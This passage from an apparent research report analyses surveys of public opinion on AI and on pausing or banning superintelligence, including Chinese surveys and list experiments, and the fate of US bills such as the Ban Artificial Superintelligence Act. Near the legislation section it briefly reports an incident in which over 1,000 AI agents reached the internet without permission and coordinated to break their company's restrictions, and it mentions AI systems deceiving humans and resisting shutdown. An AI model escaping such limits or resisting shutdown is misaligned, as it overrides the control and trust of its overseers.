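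Subtracting the average score for risks from the average for benefits removes any acquiescence that raises both equally. The result is −0.12 in Taiwan, −0.75 in the United States and between −0.54 (Italy) and −1.18 (France) in the European countries. Taiwan's is still the highest, so its relative optimism is probably real, but it is unclear how much of it is greater hope and how much is less worry. If acquiescence had no effect, the Taiwanese are more hopeful than Americans and a little less worried. If it added a full point to every Taiwanese score, they are no more hopeful than Americans but much less worried.

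A similar tendency probably raised the Chinese ratings in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on regulation. Jungherr and colleagues tested whether scores meant the same thing in each country, but only for their questions on military AI. They could compare countries' averages when they treated lethal and non-lethal uses as separate scales, but not when they combined the two.

The form of the question also affects how positive global opinion of AI looks. In September 2026, Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries, five days apart, with nearly opposite headlines. Pew found more concern than excitement in most countries. Gallup found more positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of its 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

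The questions probably matter more than any difference between the two lists of countries. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. Participants objected to choosing between "hopeful" and "worried". One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore decided to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling in its World Poll. It also decided not to ask people who had never heard of AI.

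The difference between regions remained when the question changed. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, and Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, found high levels of worry in Western countries in Gallup's data. Surveys are more reliable for comparing how worried different publics are than for judging whether the world as a whole is hopeful.

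### People who have heard little about AI

Pew found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per person and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI. That share was 53% in Japan, 47% in the United States, 21% in South Korea, 18% in Indonesia and 14% in India. One explanation for Asian optimism is that many people haven't yet heard about the dangers.

Missing answers and low awareness of AI only partly explain why fewer Indians than Americans are mainly concerned about it. In India, 26% of respondents gave no answer about their feelings, which lowers every percentage. Among those who did answer, 26% were mainly concerned, still only about half the American share. Greater awareness also does not reliably bring more concern, since the Japanese had heard more about AI than Americans and were far less concerned. Within countries, people with less education have usually heard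 less about AI and tend to be more concerned about it.

Low awareness makes the answers less meaningful. In Indonesia, 43% had heard nothing about AI and 54% had heard at least a little, yet 95% said how they felt about its growing use. If interviewers asked everyone that question, at least 41% of Indonesian adults (95 − 54) gave an opinion on something they had not heard of. The figure for India is at least 28%. Many of these people may have chosen "equally concerned and excited" as the safest answer.

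Bangladesh was an extreme case among the few countries in Pew's 2026 survey where more people were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. Only 10% were mainly excited, so around four in five people or more must have had mixed feelings or given no answer, and it would be misleading to call the public optimistic.

### Growth, government and everyday use

People who have seen new technology make their country richer may expect AI to do the same. GZERO Media links optimism in developing countries to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunity. Taiwanese respondents agreed more strongly than Americans that AI would bring major economic expansion (5.23 against 4.68), and Japan, which has grown slowly for decades, is less enthusiastic than South Korea. Poland, one of Europe's faster-growing economies, had the most excited European public in the Google survey. None of these surveys tested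 the explanation directly, and Brazilians were also enthusiastic in the online surveys, although Brazil's economy has not grown particularly fast.

Trust in government is a more promising explanation, because it varies widely between countries in both kinds of sample. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. People who were enthusiastic about AI also tended to trust their country more, but Indonesians had high trust and only ordinary levels of excitement. Trust also depends on who is in power. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

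High trust could raise or lower support for a pause. A Singaporean who believes the government has AI under control may see no need to halt it. But if the government proposed a halt, the same person might accept it more readily than an American would.

Everyday use has the strongest statistical link with optimism. Across the 21 countries in the Google survey, the share of people who had used AI in the past year correlates with the share who leaned towards excitement at about 0.83. In India, 86% had used it and 69% leaned towards excitement, compared with 46% and 44% in Japan. The United States is an exception, since Americans used AI more than the Japanese but were much less excited.

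The correlation does not show that using AI makes people like it. People who already like AI are more likely to try it, and an online sample full of technology enthusiasts will show both high use and high excitement. The same doubt applies to a 47-country survey of employees by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which more than 80% in India and China regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most Western countries. Stanford HAI warns that such online surveys can over-represent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. The differences held after the researchers controlled for age and education, but these controls can't correct for differences between people who are online and people who are not. Other data in the AI Index show that adoption across whole populations is higher in richer countries.

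### From optimism to views on a halt

Most of the results above concern products that people already use, and none comes from a question about pausing or banning AI. In Gallup's test interviews, participants generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". An Indian who is excited about AI in this sense could consistently support a ban on superintelligence, because the ban would not affect today's chatbots.

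The fears behind calls for a halt also exist in countries that are optimistic about AI. Many respondents in Public First's 15 countries said that scenarios in which AI "takes control" were a major source of anxiety. Taiwanese respondents scored well above the midpoint of the scale on fears of losing control and of existential threats, although a tendency to agree with survey statements may account for some of that.

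Fear of AI also doesn't necessarily lead to support for restricting it. Jungherr and colleagues found that each extra point on the risk scale went with 0.10 points more support for military use of AI, though they had expected less support. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous don't want their own country to fall behind. Another is that some people regard AI as important, for good and ill. Acquiescence might also contribute, since people who rate everything highly would score high on both. If the first explanation is right, a frightened public might want its government to build superintelligence before a rival does.

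Optimism was linked much more strongly than fear to support for military AI, which was 0.45 points higher for each extra point on the benefits scale. By analogy, people who expect a lot of good from AI will probably be less willing to stop its development, and support for a pause may well be lower in South Korea than in the United States. The size of any such difference is unknown. National averages also hide most of the disagreement, because only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between the nine countries rather than between people in the same country.

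A few surveys taken only in China have asked about a pause directly, but they used questions of their own.

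## What is known about Chinese opinion on a pause

Two surveys in China have measured support for a six-month pause on advanced AI. Support was 33% in April 2023 and 35% a year later, compared with 51% to 69% in American polls in April 2023. One Chinese sample consisted mostly of people who already used large AI models, and the other of students at the country's two most prestigious universities, so neither represents the Chinese public.

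### An online questionnaire in April 2023

The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports the views of 566 people who filled in an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter. The Beijing centre does not explain how it found them, but says they came from most of China's provinces. The numbers of people in the table below are the published shares multiplied by 566.

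| Answer | Share (%) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39 | 155 |
| Pause all research on large AI models for six months | 5.65 | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57 | 173 |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51 | 167 |
| Unexplained remainder | 6.88 | 39 |

The first two answers add up to 33.04%. All four add up to only 93.12%, and the centre doesn't say how the other 39 people answered. Even if all of them wanted a pause, support would be about 40%.

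A bigger problem is that the answers mix whether a pause is desirable with whether it would work. A person who would welcome a pause but expected companies to ignore it had to choose between supporting it and calling it ineffective. If all 167 doubters would have liked a pause that worked, support for the idea was about 63%. Some of their comments, such as that truly stopping is impossible, suggest doubts about feasibility more than opposition. Others thought large models were overrated and the fears about them meaningless.

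Among people who clearly took a side, 52% (187 of 360) supported a pause. The equivalent share in YouGov's American experiment that month was between 72% and 76%, so a gap of at least 20 points remains even when those who took no clear side are excluded.

The respondents were far from typical. Only four months after the release of ChatGPT, 92% already knew about "giant AI models" before taking the survey, and 85% used related products at least occasionally. Many worked in AI. Of those who worked on large models, 46% did not support a pause, while people in psychology, health care and the humanities were more favourable to a pause than people in AI and computer science. A sample with fewer AI specialists might therefore have shown somewhat more support. However, the comparison between fields is unreliable because the group working on large models appears to have been small. The two percentages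 published for it, 45.71% and 81.43%, match 32 and 57 people out of 70, and a group of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

The survey's first author, Zeng Yi, runs the centre. He signed the open letter, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). If his views influenced who took part or how they answered, they probably raised the level of support for a pause that the survey measured.

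A much larger share, 90.81%, wanted an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" to be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services. So did 83% of those who opposed the pause. The question included no drawbacks or alternatives. The same was true of the statement that AI needs careful management, which 91% of Americans and Europeans agreed with.

### Students at two elite universities

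Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University on 18–20 April 2024 for *Survey* (2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. They recruited students through "Treehole", a pair of online forums, each open only to current students of one of the universities, and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat.

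In the survey, 35% of students supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on building large-scale AI, 43% opposed it, and 21% were neutral or unsure. The opponents' eight-point lead is larger than its margin of error, which would be about 5.4 points for a random sample of this size.

Several of the questions followed American polls from 2023, mostly one by Rethink Priorities. The wording was often similar but not identical.

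| Topic | Chinese students (%) | American adults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | For 35, against 43 | For 51, against 25 |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80 | 48 |
| Government should regulate AI | 85 | 70 |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50 | 67 |
| Worried that AI could threaten or end the human race | 17 | 46 |
| Little or no worry about AI's effects on their own life | 49 | 72 |

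The students were much less worried than Americans about human survival, yet surprisingly, fewer of them were relaxed about AI in their own lives (last row). Part of the difference may come from the answer options, since a fifth of the students were neutral or uncertain. But the result does not fit the idea that these students were simply untroubled by AI.

Neutral answers can't explain the 16-point gap in support for a pause, because about as many Americans as Chinese students gave them. The type of respondent might explain much of the gap, because a fair comparison would compare these students with students at Harvard or Stanford. In the French poll of 2023, for example, people with the least education were about four times as likely as those with the most to want to prevent the development of AI.

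The sample's 60% share of men matters less. If women were ten points more supportive of a pause than men, an evenly split sample would show support only one point higher. Timing could matter more, because the open letter calling for a six-month pause was a year old by the time of the survey and no pause had happened.

Corvino and Li also asked whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 61% disagreed. Acquiescence would have reduced that figure, since people who agree with everything would have said that cooperation was unnecessary. (The article's executive summary misprints this 61% as 7%, and the 85% for government regulation as 31%.)

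Students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intend, last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans also ranked AI last in the survey by Rethink Priorities, so the ranking is not evidence of a difference between the two countries. When Corvino and Li asked which of AI's own risks were most concerning, surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first choices, and existential risk received the second most.

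In both Chinese surveys, some respondents were optimistic about AI and also supported a pause. In the 2023 survey, 86% expected large AI models to have a positive effect on society and 33% wanted a pause, so at least 19% (33 + 86 − 100) held both views. That is more than half of those who wanted a pause. Among the students, the overlap was at least 15%. High Chinese optimism about AI in international surveys therefore doesn't imply opposition to a pause.

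### Growing worry in Chinese cities

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, has surveyed a wider public. In *Cognition and Empowerment* (2024), Yang and Zhang compare its surveys of 4,000 people in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. Both surveys covered adult internet users in 20 cities, with quotas to match each city's population.

Agreement with the statement "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points between the two surveys, and agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell. Both changes appeared among younger and older people and among those with and without a degree. People also became more anxious about failing to keep up with technology, especially those over 35 or without a degree.

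The academy's researchers converted answers on a five-point scale into scores out of 100, so these points are not percentages of people. Each step on the scale is worth 20 or 25 points, depending on the method, so a 10-point rise means the average answer moved by half a step or less. That is a moderate change over four years, and it doesn't show how many people became worried.

Much of the worry was about everyday problems. In 2023, 49% of respondents had followed news about criminals using AI for phone and online fraud, more than had followed any other recent AI story.

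City residents had also become less confident about China's position in AI. Agreement that Chinese AI was among the best in the world fell from about 70 points to 60, and more people thought China could not match the United States. This could raise or lower support for a pause. A pause on systems above GPT-4 would have restrained American companies first and given Chinese ones time to catch up. But someone who believes China is behind might resent any limit on its progress. Yang and Zhang report no question about a pause that would show which effect is stronger.

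### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

No known survey from 2025 or 2026, in English or Chinese, asks people in China about pausing or banning superintelligence, though one may have appeared without attracting notice abroad. A 2023 survey by the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence came closer to the subject than most. It asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a term that covered artificial general intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence. Corvino and Li report that 76% thought people could build it, but most did not expect it before 2050. They report no results on whether strong AI should be banned.

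Some newer surveys cover related questions. Jungherr and colleagues included China in a survey in early 2026 and asked about existential threats from AI, but not about halting it. In the regulatory experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg in December 2025, the 2,036 Chinese respondents preferred rules written by government to rules written by technology firms. They also preferred national to international regulation, unlike respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain.

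The preference for national rules is relevant because a worldwide pause would need an international agreement. The preference also seems to conflict with the students' belief that AI will not be safe without American cooperation. But the samples were different, and a person could want China to write its own rules and still agree on some limits with the United States.

### Access and official messages

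Surveys with better samples often leave China out, as Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries did. Political polling still takes place in China. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, describes continuous survey research since the 1980s and new projects under way despite a tighter research climate under Xi Jinping. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (March 2026) covered a survey of mainland opinion by two American institutions, the Carter Center and Emory University. If researchers can publish what mainlanders think of Taiwan and a trade war, they could probably ask about a pause on AI too, so the lack of data may be due as much to a lack of interest as to restrictions.

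Respondents' answers also depend on what they have been able to learn. In ordinary surveys, almost 80% of Chinese citizens support the social credit systems that local governments use to reward and punish behaviour, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Kostka, 2022) describes an experiment on 750 college students in three regions, in which support fell significantly among those who learned that the state could use the system for repression. Many supporters in ordinary surveys are presumably sincere, but they have not heard the main argument against the system.

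Official Chinese messages about AI are mostly hopeful, but people in China can also read warnings. In September 2026, the state news agency Xinhua publicised a survey in which 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) suggested practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and familiarity with rapid change as reasons. Seven months earlier, the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), had printed an interview about superintelligence in which Zeng Yi said it was better to slow down slightly and build solid foundations for safety than to rush. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), had the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". Arguments for caution about AI are therefore available to Chinese readers in a way that arguments against social credit were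 not, though readers may see them much less often than praise for AI.

### How researchers measure concealed opinions

People in China may also hide their opinions from pollsters. A list experiment can estimate how many do so without asking anyone to reveal a sensitive opinion.

*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) reports several list experiments on 1,602 internet users in China, run between April and June 2018. One randomly chosen group saw a list of four items: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. A second group saw the same list with "the central government" added. People reported how many items they trusted but not which ones, so nobody had to say outright that they distrusted the government. Suppose the first group trusted 2.0 items on average and the second group 2.7. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so the extra 0.7 must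 come from the added item, and about 70% of respondents trust the central government.

The researchers also asked about each subject directly. The difference between the two results is an estimate of how many people overstate their support.

| Opinion | Direct question (%) | List experiment (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the central government | 90.4 | 76.7 | 13.7 |
| Trust local government | 72.3 | 67.0 | 5.3 |
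| Support removing the presidential term limit | 59.6 | 37.0 | 22.6 |

The term limit was an unusually delicate subject because China had abolished it only weeks before the survey. The direct result for this question leaves out people who gave a neutral answer. By the list measure, only 44% of them supported abolishing it, so most appear to have opposed the change without saying so.

Other studies have produced very different estimates of self-censorship. Nicholson and Huang cite earlier estimates for trust in national leaders or the central government, ranging from 4 points in a face-to-face national survey to 28 points in an online one. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, found 16 to 22 points, most of it among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. They warn that self-censorship may systematically bias comparisons between democracies and authoritarian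 states.

*Do Citizens in Authoritarian Countries Censor Themselves?* (Dai 2014) reports a list experiment in Beijing in which people concealed their views more on fundamental political issues than on economic ones. It also found more self-censorship among elderly people than among younger ones, so it is hard to predict how much the students at Peking and Tsinghua would have hidden.

List experiments are imprecise because they mix the answer of interest with answers about drug users and the police. The estimate for trust in local government was 67%, but the range of plausible values extended below 50%, a margin of error of at least 17 points. Some researchers also doubt that concealment is as common as people assume. *In Search of Self-Censorship* calls the evidence for it in authoritarian systems limited, and *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) cites work in which direct questions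 did better than list experiments in some settings.

### The likely effect on support for a pause

People who conceal their views in surveys usually shift their answers towards what they think the government's position is. China treats AI as a national priority, so opposing a halt is probably the safer answer, and some supporters of a pause may have hidden their view. If so, the two surveys understated support.

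The pressure was probably mild, since a six-month pause on large AI systems is a less dangerous topic than how long the president may stay in power. When the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence asked its question, the open letter was so new that few people could have known the official view. The students answered a year later and had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of repercussions was difficult to control for, but they meant most of their questions, including the one on a pause, to be apolitical.

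Nobody appears to have run a list experiment on a pause, but the political ones can be used for a rough estimate. If the students hid their support for a pause to the same degree as people in 2018 hid their views of local government, the central government or the term limit, true support would be about 40%, 49% or 58%, compared with the 35% who stated their support. Only the 58% estimate exceeds the lowest American figure of 51%, and it holds only if the students were as guarded about AI as people in 2018 were about the presidential term limit.

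Adjusting for neutral answers gives a similar result. Among respondents who gave a neutral answer about the term limit, 56% secretly held the less official view. If the same share of the 21% of students who took no side secretly supported a pause, support would rise by about 12 points to 47%. Concealment could therefore explain much of the gap with the United States, but it would have to be quite strong to explain all of it.

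The bias could also have raised stated support. Safety is an official goal too, and a worldwide pause in 2024 would have restrained American companies as much as Chinese ones, so a student who wanted to sound responsible and patriotic could have supported it. On balance, though, concealment more plausibly lowered stated support than raised it.

The bias in future surveys may be stronger and easier to predict. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry rejected calls for a slowdown and saw no reason for a pause, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Respondents who have heard this know which answer is official. Supporting government regulation has long been the safe answer, so the 85% support among students may be too high. Subtracting 28 points, the largest estimate that Nicholson and Huang cite, would still leave a majority of 57%.

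## Whether public support has led to legislation in the United States, Britain and the European Union

By early December 2026, Congress, the British Parliament and the European Union had passed no law to pause or ban advanced AI. Two American legislators had published a bill that would do so, Britain's prime minister had called for international principles, and the European Union had moved to delay part of its existing AI law. American voters had more success opposing data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

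### When opinion changes the law

The best-known study of how opinion affects American law is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They compared how well three things predicted the outcome: middle-income people's opinions, the opinions of people near the top of the income scale, and the positions of major interest groups. Middle-income opinion predicted policy moderately well by itself, but its effect fell almost to zero once they accounted for the other two.

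In the same data, narrow majorities in favour of a change got it about 30% of the time, and majorities of around 80% got it about 43% of the time. We should therefore expect most proposals with 60 or 70% support to fail, whatever their subject. The lack of an American ban on superintelligence is weak evidence that politicians are ignoring voters on AI in particular. It is also early to judge, since the first poll to find a majority for a ban dates from 2023 and Gilens and Page allowed four years for a change to be adopted.

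Several political scientists dispute what Gilens and Page concluded about ordinary citizens. Omar Bashir argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that their method understates the influence of middle-income Americans, because the opinions of middle-income and rich Americans are so closely correlated. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have little influence of their own.

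This dispute matters for AI only if richer people are less willing to restrict it, and there are hints that they are. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, people with high incomes, high education and professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation. The size of any such divide over a ban is unknown.

Salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, has a more consistent effect. Paul Burstein's review *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases researchers had tested, and that the effect was stronger on salient issues. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) studied rules on corporate takeovers in four countries and found that organised business usually prevails when voters pay little attention. Legislators can easily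 disregard even a large majority if it rarely thinks about the subject.

Parties and legislative procedure also keep some laws from matching public opinion. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared 39 policies across the American states with opinion in each state. The law matched the majority view only about half the time, partly because governing parties took policy further toward their own ideology than voters wanted. *Setting the Agenda* (Cox and McCubbins, 2005) shows that leaders in the House of Representatives seldom allow a vote on a bill that most of their own party opposes, even if it would pass.

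### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. His call came about three years after the AIMS survey found 63% support for banning smarter-than-human AI.

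*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government.

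The word "match" makes the ban broader than press accounts suggest. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) both describe a ban on AI that exceeds human ability. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. According to Axios, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban might cover a product already on the market. Many of the 68% of likely voters who backed the proposal in the Data for Progress poll were probably thinking of AI further in the future.

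The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. If a regulator read "deceive" broadly, the ban could apply to current models too.

Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it to the public. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs.

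People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls.

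The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their ability to keep it safe. It also cites an incident in July in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet without permission and coordinated to break the company's restrictions.

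Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, did not endorse it. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it, and the reports of its launch name no other sponsors. No committee or chamber appears to have voted on it by early December. Unpassed bills expire at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

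### The data-centre moratorium and the milder bills

Sanders had already tried a less direct way of slowing AI. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres. They wanted to allow time for strong national safeguards, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

The draft text, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Nobody could build or upgrade such a site until Congress had passed laws that

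- require federal approval of AI products before their release
- protect workers from losing their jobs to AI and share the industry's wealth with the public
- stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and let local communities reject them

The new laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. This conditional halt applies only to the construction of data centres, so a company could continue to train more powerful models in those it already had. The draft quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, so it was clearly written with advanced AI in mind as well as electricity bills.

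To address the objection that a halt would help other countries, the draft would also forbid the export of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. The industry objected mainly on economic grounds. The Data Center Coalition warned that a moratorium would lead to the loss of hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and billions of dollars in local tax revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

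Other members of Congress proposed rules that would let development continue. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them and revoking their access to computer systems. Common Dreams reports that these standards would be voluntary.

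| Bill | Main sponsors | Main effect | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | No new or upgraded AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards | Introduced, March 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and federal officials may step in | Proposed after the July 2026 incident |
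| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | Voluntary standards for AI agents | Introduced, September 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (Republican) | Developers must install a means for humans to shut down their systems | Blocked in the Senate, September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI | Unveiled, September 2026 |

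The most informative case is the Emergency Button Act, which the Senate blocked even though its sponsor belonged to the majority party and it would not have stopped anyone from building anything (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Voters strongly support this sort of measure. In September, 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Congress has not passed the rules that voters like best, so its inaction can't be mainly due to many people preferring guardrails to a ban.

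A legislator could share the public's worry and still reasonably vote against a kill-switch bill. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued that mandatory monitoring would be more useful because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down.

### President Trump and competition with China

President Trump is the most visible obstacle to a slowdown. At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said the United States was winning the race to develop it. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, according to Roll Call. Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban the next day, while China's president, Xi Jinping, was in Washington on a state visit. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence.

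Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown is competition with China, which matters less to the public than keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. Many people presumably want both, so the president appears to differ from most voters on how much each goal matters.

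Others share Trump's worry about a halt in one country. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), treats this objection as the main argument against a moratorium and tests it with game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute.

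In the model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Winning the race safely is worth 1. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe in which both states would lose an amount *C*, which can be larger than 1. If *C* is 5, the expected loss from that risk is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, or three-quarters of the value of a safe win.

The best choice also depends on how close the race is and how much the winner gains:

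- When both states think *C* is low, and especially when they are nearly level, each fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe, and both race.
- When both think it is very high, both pause without needing an agreement.
- In between, there can be a range in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.
- If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the weaker one races to catch up.

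The model shows that a pause can be in a country's own interest, but not that one is in America's interest now. Roussel and colleagues say that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. They cite polls as evidence that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as costly. But governments make the choice in the model, so public worry would matter only if it changed a government's estimate of *C*. Trump's comments at the United Nations, which came after several months of alarming news about AI, gave little sign that public worry had changed his government's estimate.

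### AI in the November midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the election of 3 November 2026. Steinhauser called it the "AI election" and told Giella that voters had rejected the big technology companies. Most of the evidence that AI affected votes concerns data centres, and even that is mixed.

Candidates thought the subject would influence votes. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites an analysis which found that candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their websites, with data centres by far the most common topic. Candidates from both parties opposed data centres. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that Chuck Gray, a Wyoming Republican, won a House primary after calling for a federal ban on them. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed called for state and federal moratoriums on data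 centres and won a Senate seat in November.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having a data centre built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

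These exit polls can't show how many people changed their vote. Someone who opposes data centres but has always voted Democratic adds to the association between opposing them and voting Democratic, even though the issue didn't change their vote. The behaviour of Republican opponents suggests that party loyalty usually mattered more to them than data centres. Exit polls reported by CBS News (2026) also suggest that the economy and inflation were the main reasons for the Democrats' victory.

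Election spending is no better as evidence. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), political groups funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. A rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Leading the Future's side spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost.

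However, most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which of the two networks had backed them. If voters had been punishing opponents of regulation, the Republicans supported by Public First should have done better. A general swing against the president's party is a simpler explanation. Public First also spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in New York, but he lost. The winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so his loss is also weak evidence of what voters wanted.

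There is even less evidence about superintelligence. A few days before the election, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building it. That doesn't show whether they would give up a candidate they otherwise liked over the issue. Steinhauser's polling, in which 81% wanted candidates who support AI safety, has the same weakness, and few people would say they wanted a candidate who opposed AI safety.

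Voters may also have been unsure which party to reward. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans in a late-September AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published the same month, reported a significant Democratic lead on the issue. The two pollsters may have asked about this differently, and Rasmussen surveyed voters while AP-NORC surveyed all adults. If AP-NORC is right, voters worried about AI had no obvious way to vote for a slowdown.

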